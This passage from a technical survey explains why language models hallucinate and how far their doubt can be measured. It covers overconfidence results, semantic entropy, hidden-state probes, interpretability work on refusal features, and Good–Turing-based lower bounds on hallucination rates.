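On software repairs that needed many steps, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling the repairs they would complete from those they would fail, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. Predicting success at programming also differs from judging whether one can recall a fact.

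Kalai and colleagues also found overconfidence on factual questions. They gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. In one version, abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earned nothing, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. For each of the four models, fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right. When the threshold was 90%, fewer than 90% were right.

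### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model's confidence score can be good even if the model has no information about its own knowledge. Questions about obscure people are hard for every model, so a score based only on how obscure the person is would still separate many right answers from wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training text. They trained each model to estimate P(IK), then looked at the trivia questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B.

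| Which model was right | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points. If P(IK) measured only how hard a question is for models in general, A and B should have given higher scores to the same questions.

In a further test, they trained each model to predict its own successes and the other's. B was better than A at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. But the two models were equally good at predicting A's successes, both scoring 0.863.

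Later work with larger models found even less self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict which of Llama3-70B's answers to exam questions were right, and its predictions were better than Llama's own. Qwen might have had an advantage because it could answer more of the questions, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the predictor Llama's answer. They again found little sign that a model has special information about whether its own answers are right.

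Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Any two of the three models they studied were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicts one model's success will usually predict another's. They therefore tested their predictors only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

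Their predictors were small classifiers that used a model's internal activity while it processed the question. On factual questions where models disagreed, classifiers using the model's own activity consistently predicted its correctness better than those using another model's, by about 5%. Using the model's own activity gave no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem itself, while the facts a model can recall depend on its training. Prediction was also less accurate on the questions where models disagreed than on the full set, so self-knowledge is a weaker guide on the questions where it would add the most.

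*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no special self-knowledge in a related test, where models saw records of their past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in various evaluations. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the results, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same records. The test measured behaviour, not correctness, but both lines of work suggest that a developer who wants to know when a model will fail may learn more from its record, or from a stronger model, than from asking it.

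### Why calibration error does not measure hallucination

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, has made calibration error a familiar measure. Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for the test and calculates calibration error from the confidence that models state. Scale AI uses the root mean square (RMS) version, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in expected calibration error.

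In 2025, OpenAI noted that most models had calibration errors above 70% on this test. A model that reported 85% confidence in every answer and got 15% right would have an error of 70%. Errors this large show that models are severely overconfident on these questions, but calibration error does not measure how often they hallucinate.

OpenAI gives two extreme cases in which calibration error doesn't track hallucination. A model that always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are false, and of 100% if they are all right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case. Arguably, the false answers in the first case aren't hallucinations under a narrow definition, because a confidence of 0% is a clear warning. OpenAI thinks withholding such answers may still be better in many applications, especially for users who ignore the warnings. The second case is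 a problem for the measure whether the definition is narrow or broad.

Calibration error also depends on how hard the test is. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is the share of answers it gets wrong. That error would be 90% on a test where it got 10% right and 5% on a test where it got 95% right. A newer model may therefore have a lower calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam only because it has learned more of the answers.

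Post-training can reduce hallucination by worsening distributional calibration, which is how closely the model matches its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this as a trade-off that developers were already making, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that finished models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. A pretrained model that has never seen a person's birthday may spread its probability over many dates, because the training text contains many birthdays. A finished model should move most of that probability to "I don't know", even though that reply is much rarer in the training text. It could still report accurate percentages for the answers it does give.

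## Can a model's doubt be read from repeated answers or from its internal activity?

A model's doubt can be read from both repeated answers and internal activity, to a useful extent. A model that is guessing tends to change its answer from one attempt to the next, and a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity can often detect false statements. Neither method catches every error, and withholding the answers they flag also removes many correct ones. Models also often answer when their internal activity contains evidence that they should decline, so some of that evidence never reaches the user.

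### Comparing repeated answers

The chatbot in OpenAI's example gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, and anyone who saw all three would have known not to trust them. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, automates this comparison. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and scores how well each sentence of the original response agrees with them. An invented detail is unlikely to appear in many of the samples. The method compares only the model's own responses, so it needs no reference database and works on commercial chatbots whose internal activity is hidden.

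*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes three ways of scoring agreement: measuring how similar the sentences are, checking whether the texts give the same answers to questions, and counting shared sequences of words. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) reports that prompting a language model to make the comparison worked best but needed a lot of computation. Its test used 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people, and scored whole sentences, although one sentence can contain both true and false claims. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore checks individual facts, and *SelfCheck-Eval* also looks for words that are improbable given the other samples.

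Two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured how much the meaning varies. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. GPT-3.5 made these judgements in the main experiments.
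3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is low when one group dominates and high when the answers are spread over many.

The formula for the last step is:

Semantic entropy = − Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, computed from the model's token probabilities if they are available. Otherwise P(c) is the share of the samples that fall in the group, which worked about as well.

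For example, a model might give ten answers about someone's year of birth, of which six mean 1961, three mean 1962 and one means 1963. The three meanings contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If nine answers mean 1961 and one means 1962, the entropy falls to 0.33. It is zero if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. A developer can choose a threshold and have the system decline to answer when the entropy is above it.

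Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong. The two answers differ by only one letter, but they name different mutations, so they fall into different groups.

Across five question sets and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.691, and P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, scored 0.698. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap might be smaller for more capable models.

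Longer text takes more work. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a long response needs many extra samples. (Comparing just two answers is much cheaper, and the section on why finished models guess describes an experiment that does so.)

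Newer comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.3-70B in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). On short trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.81. A simpler measure, how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored slightly higher at 0.84 and needs no extra samples. On long answers, both scored 0.71.

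*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used semantic entropy for a different task, telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Semantic entropy's average AUROC across ten models was only 0.53, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that semantic entropy is zero both when a model replies "I don't know" ten times and when it gives the same confident answer ten times.

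### Errors that the model repeats

The main weakness of all these methods is that a model can give the same false answer every time. If it has learned a common misconception from its training text, ten samples may repeat it in ten different wordings. The semantic entropy is then zero, and the system will treat the answer as reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, in which the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They call these errors confabulations, but Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist under every variation they tried. The AUROC of 0.790 covers both arbitrary and consistent errors, so the method would probably score higher on the arbitrary ones alone. Farquhar and colleagues took its success as evidence that arbitrary errors were a large part of the total,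 but the models they tested are now several generations old.

A low temperature hides doubt, and reinforcement learning may too, because both concentrate probability on a few responses. If a finished model gives 99% of its probability to one wrong answer, ten samples will usually all agree, and comparing them can't reveal doubt that is no longer in the output distribution.

Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer was flagged as a likely error. A question with many right answers, such as naming a river in France, would cause the same problem.

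### Detecting errors from hidden states

Researchers who have access to a model's internals can look for doubt without sampling again. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of typically thousands of numbers, the token's hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns this list into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

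p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 1, and the constant was −1. The total would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe's estimated probability of an error would be 73%.

To train a probe, researchers collect the model's hidden states for statements they know to be true or false, then adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. The model doesn't change. It computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

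Farquhar and colleagues trained an early classifier of this kind on 400 examples from each set of questions, but it did not do very well, with an average AUROC of 0.687. It did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. They saw this as a serious weakness, because a warning matters most when users ask about something new.

Obeso and colleagues got much better results with far more training data. They wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers while the model was still writing. They gave models thousands of prompts about scientific topics, famous people, references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The probe trained on these labels scores every token, and each name, date or citation gets the highest score among its tokens. This helps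 because the error may lie in a single token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

They also tried a stronger version that trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, together with the probe. The table shows each method's AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
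| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical prompts or the mathematics problems, so their success there suggests they detect something more general than invented names. Transfer between long and short answers was uneven. On trivia questions, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap.

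*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors in use. When Obeso and colleagues set the adapter probe to wrongly flag 10% of the supported items in long factual answers, it caught 72% of the unsupported ones. If 20 of the 100 names and dates in an answer were invented, the probe would catch about 14 of them and also flag 8 of the 80 genuine ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false.

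Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make Llama-3.3-70B abstain on SimpleQA. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the system stopped and said "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for any token went above a threshold. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose, but a threshold that meaningfully reduced false answers also removed about half of the right ones. They concluded that the method wasn't yet reliable enough for production use.

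The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 sampled items. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes were therefore trained on some wrong labels, and the tests counted some correct predictions as mistakes. The method is also less suited to false claims about real things, such as the claim that Charles Darwin studied at Oxford.

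These probes may not measure what a particular model knows. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on one model and had that model read another model's answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own answers. They concluded that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that models share. This fits the finding in the previous section that much of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from recognizing questions that are difficult for any model.

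### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

A probe may find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each hidden state into a sum of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Many features become active on a recognisable subject, which makes them easier to interpret than the hidden state's original numbers.

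Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active for one group but not the other. The best ones separated known from unknown names across all four subjects. One feature was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for the made-up player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

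The next step was to add a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state h:

h_new = h + α × d

When Ferrando and colleagues used the "unknown" feature in this way, the chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature, the model declined far less often. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

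The features were already present in the pretrained model, before any training to act as an assistant. Post-training therefore seems to connect "I don't know" to an existing signal. The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall by reducing attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

The same study found that the model's own reports were less accurate than its internal activity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A separate feature, active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 before the model began to reply.

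In 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its researchers were surprised to find that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active at the start of any conversation. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress this group and the model answers. For example, it said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it did not recognise the name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

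This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the refusal. Turning these features down far enough made the model decline. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

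This would explain why models sometimes invent facts about moderately famous people while admitting ignorance about obscure ones. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to see clear effects. Activating the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering the question about Michael Jordan, so the account probably covers only part of what happens.

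### Why models answer despite internal signs of doubt

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the accompanying passage does not contain it, or a necessary document is missing.

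Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a raw score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", with all the others:

Margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. However, it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

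To find which components produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate an adjustable multiplier that could reduce its output. They trained the multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to push every multiplier up in one run and down in another. They call the components whose multipliers stayed put despite this pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of the model. Components that promote an answer are more common in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstention tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

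Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by three. On average, the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they wrongly abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Since half of the questions were answerable, the total number of these errors hardly changed, which means the models abstained more often without getting better at choosing when to abstain.

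It also had little effect on the two Gemma models. False answers fell from 43.3% to 40.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.9% to 25.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model, while in Qwen 3.5 4B they fell from 38.0% to 14.7%. At an amplification factor of 1,000, the rate of false answers in most models was almost back to its starting level, but in both Gemma models it fell well below the level reached at a factor of three.

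Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit than from amplifying it. They left the models unchanged and trained a small classifier on how much each component contributed to the margin. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that false answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, so most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. The classifier also beat the default on two new sets of questions, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

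The final margin can hide opposing contributions from different parts of the model. For example, Llama 3B confidently answered an open research question about monitoring people with multiple sclerosis. A single component added 8.27 to the margin in favour of answering, while the rest of the circuit contributed 3.74 towards abstaining. The classifier, which received each contribution as a separate input, correctly abstained.

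The classifier's advantage is good evidence that a model's activity contains information about when to abstain that does not appear in its output. But Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, not wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, such as the date of someone's birthday. The SimpleQA experiment is a better guide to how useful an internal signal is for those. In that experiment, avoiding a useful number of false answers meant losing about half of the right ones.

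## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

A language model can learn from its training text how often people state a kind of fact, such as a birthday, but not the birthdays that the text leaves out. If it then writes birthdays as often as people do, it has to make some up. Several theorems based on this reasoning give a minimum error rate for pretrained models, even if every sentence in the training text is true. For facts that follow no pattern, the minimum is roughly the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that state a fact found only once in the data.

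### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The argument starts with a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 birthday statements at random, and 200 of them concern a person who appears nowhere else in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new, because a fifth of the statements already collected concern someone who appears in none of the other 999.

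In symbols, let p be the probability that a random statement expresses a particular fact. For a sample of n statements, the two quantities are on average:

Share of the sample that states a fact seen once = Σ p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Probability that the next statement is new = Σ p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The sums run over all facts and differ by at most 1/n, which is negligible for a large sample. Statisticians call the second quantity the missing mass.

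In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this estimate to language models. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They call such facts arbitrary because nobody could work them out from other facts. A model that predicts text well should give posts like this some probability, since people do write them. But almost any such post the model invents will be false, because the possible combinations of person, meal, restaurant and day far outnumber the meals people actually ate. If half of these posts in the training data state a fact that appears there only once, about half of the ones a calibrated pretrained model writes should be false.

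Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%:

Hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, that the world doesn't change and that nobody prompts the model. Hallucinations occur even under these ideal conditions. The proof also assumes that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.

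More training text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. In many collections of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, so a fact that appeared several times on the web may appear only once in the training data.

### What "calibrated" means in these theorems

The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" concerns distributional calibration, which compares how often a model generates certain statements with how often they occur in the distribution its training text came from. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in that distribution. Confidence calibration is a different property, which compares a model's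 confidence with the share of its answers that are right, so the title doesn't mean that a model with accurate confidence must hallucinate.

A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated in this sense, so it passes the test even though nearly everything it writes is false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise points out that passing depends on how finely the test groups the statements. Even a constant model passes if all of them go into one group, but with finer groups a model must be closer to the true distribution to pass.

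Kalai and Vempala apply the calibration test to pieces of information because calibration on individual tokens doesn't ensure that a model writes sensible text. Older trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when the confidence its wording conveys is not. Suppose someone asks a pretrained model for a birthday that its training text doesn't contain, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are accurate, because each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But the software then picks one date and prints it as a plain statement, so the answer is wrong 364 times out of 365 and the reader never sees the low probability.

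A finished assistant that says "I don't know" instead of guessing gives up distributional calibration but not confidence calibration, so a model doesn't have to hallucinate to have accurate confidence.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only arbitrary facts and leaves out prompts and abstention. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result from what they call the is-it-valid problem, in which a classifier must decide whether a text is valid or an error. They show that a calibrated model that does badly at this task must also generate errors.

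The theorem uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from, which contains no errors, and p̂ is the distribution that the model has learned.
- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.

Half of the test examples for the classifier come from p, and the other half are errors picked from E with equal probability. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text "valid" if p̂ gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The share of test examples that it labels wrongly is err_iiv. Finally, T is the set of texts above the threshold, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to this set:

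δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

Theorem 1 then states that for any language model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold:

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels "valid". Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
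2. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it labels "error". Since half of the test comes from p, doubling their share of the test gives their probability under p. This is also the total probability that p gives to everything below the threshold, because p contains no errors.
3. The model's own total below the threshold can be smaller than this by at most δ.
4. Only a little of the model's total can go to valid texts. There are at most |V| of them below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

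Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

For example, an unseen birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the classifier labels them all "error". It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

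Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know", which counts as a second valid text, while the training distribution always states the date. The classifier still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still ½. But "I don't know" is now above the threshold, and its probability is 1 in the model and 0 in the training distribution, so δ is 1. The minimum error rate becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero. Since an error rate can't be negative, the theorem places no limit on this model's errors. A large δ makes the bound uninformative in the same way for any model that avoids errors by departing from its training distribution.

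The theorem therefore matters only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If the probability of every text above the threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the slope of the training loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model can make such a change.

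Anyone with access to the training text and the model's probabilities could estimate δ by comparing the shares of training texts and generated texts that are above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues cite less direct evidence, including the pretrained GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala say they study a different kind of calibration.

### How large is the minimum error rate?

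Theorem 3 applies this result to arbitrary facts and brings back the singleton rate. It imagines a set of questions, each with one right answer that chance has picked from a list of possible answers. The training data consists of N examples, and each example pairs a question with either its right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%:

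err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The 2 in the numerator counts the two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats the answers to questions that the data never answers as if chance picked them after training ended. This doesn't change the mathematics, because training can't reveal anything about those answers. The classifier's labels are already fixed by the end of training, so on these questions it is wrong half the time on average. Theorem 1, in a version that allows for prompts, doubles this half, so the model's error rate is at least about the whole missing mass. The singleton rate is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, and the term with N allows for unlucky samples.

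For birthdays, suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, each question has 364 wrong dates, and δ is zero. The second term is then 2/364, or about 0.005. The table shows how the minimum depends on the number of training examples.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (the formula gives −0.13) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
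| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The table shows that this is a good approximation only when the training set is very large. δ must also be small, because any increase in δ lowers the minimum hallucination rate by the same amount. With 100 million examples, a δ of 0.18 reduces the minimum to zero. For facts such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero, so there is no minimum, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

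The bound can't be much higher than this, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 0.20 in the case with 100 million training examples. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For a question with no answer in the data, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

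This algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose writers admit ignorance 30% of the time when asked for an obscure person's birthday. For a birthday it has never seen, the algorithm will output "I don't know" 30% of the time and guess the other 70%. It has learned how often writers didn't know the answer, not how to tell whether it has the answer itself.

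### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns tested these predictions in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2026), using models small enough for them to control the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, and the film's title, director, genre and year. A bigram model can easily recombine these items into a falsehood, such as a real film with the wrong director. Miao and Kearns varied how often each fact appeared in the data, which changed the singleton rate, and had each model generate 10,000 new statements.

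As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be well below the singleton rate without breaking the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and didn't strictly check that it held, so their results support the predicted direction of the effect more than its exact size.

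Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models miscalibrated by counting a few training statements twice. In some cases, repeating 312 of the 5,000 training statements, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate. Repeating all 5,000 had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. They think repetition works by shifting probability towards facts the model has learned with high confidence, so it generates fewer statements that it can't distinguish from falsehoods.

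They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when the singleton rate was lower. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced the hallucination rate by about 40%. T5-Small's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed roughly level after the repetition began. With ordinary training, accuracy would have kept improving slowly while the hallucination rate stayed high.

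The 40% figure probably overstates what this method could do for current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to most current chatbots than the T5 models are. Repeating them early reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by only 8 to 10% and had no lasting effect on it in the T5 models. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the four models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

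According to the bound, a pretrained model must be miscalibrated to have a hallucination rate well below the singleton rate, but miscalibration doesn't guarantee a low rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. This training can make a model miscalibrated, but it may spread probability onto statements the model has never seen, which include most of the falsehoods.

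### Hallucination without calibration

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, making a model badly calibrated removes the bound but isn't enough to eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They show that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate at some rate above zero, whether or not it is calibrated.

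The proof uses the framework's assumption that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If there are |U| of these unseen statements and at most K true statements in total, each unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. Any unseen statement that the model gives some probability to is therefore false with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this is at least 99.9%.

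This result shows only that the hallucination rate is above zero. Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out that most language models give every possible text some probability, so they must sometimes produce false ones, but hallucinations will be rare if the total probability of false texts is tiny.

Das and Srivastava therefore also prove a minimum rate. If we accept a probability ε that the bound fails, then:

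Hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε × |U|))

The innovation rate is the total probability the model assigns to unseen statements. In the same example, with ε at 5%, the factor in brackets is 0.98, so with 95% probability, at least 98% of the statements the model generates that aren't in its training data are false. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions, this one doesn't weaken as the training set grows.

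The result's apparent implication that a model can avoid falsehoods only by repeating its training data depends on how the framework defines a fact. A statement counts as true only if it has nonzero probability in the distribution the training text came from. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, anything not in Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also assumes that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. A real model, however, can produce a new true statement by correctly adding two numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

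Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle how far the result applies outside the framework. They trained models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. They judged whether about 900 of the generated texts could be reviews, and had four language models judge the output as well. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that was new. But texts that don't read like reviews are usually garbled, so they differ from hallucinations, which are plausible.

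### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton rate probably doesn't explain them. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so an article's title tends to appear on personal web pages, in indexes and in other articles' references, and few titles should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this, as does the later *Nature* article, which suggests that the model itself could be the cause. A neural network stores titles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, and does so less reliably than a database built from the same text would. If this is right, better models could stop inventing references, and no theorem about singletons rules that out.

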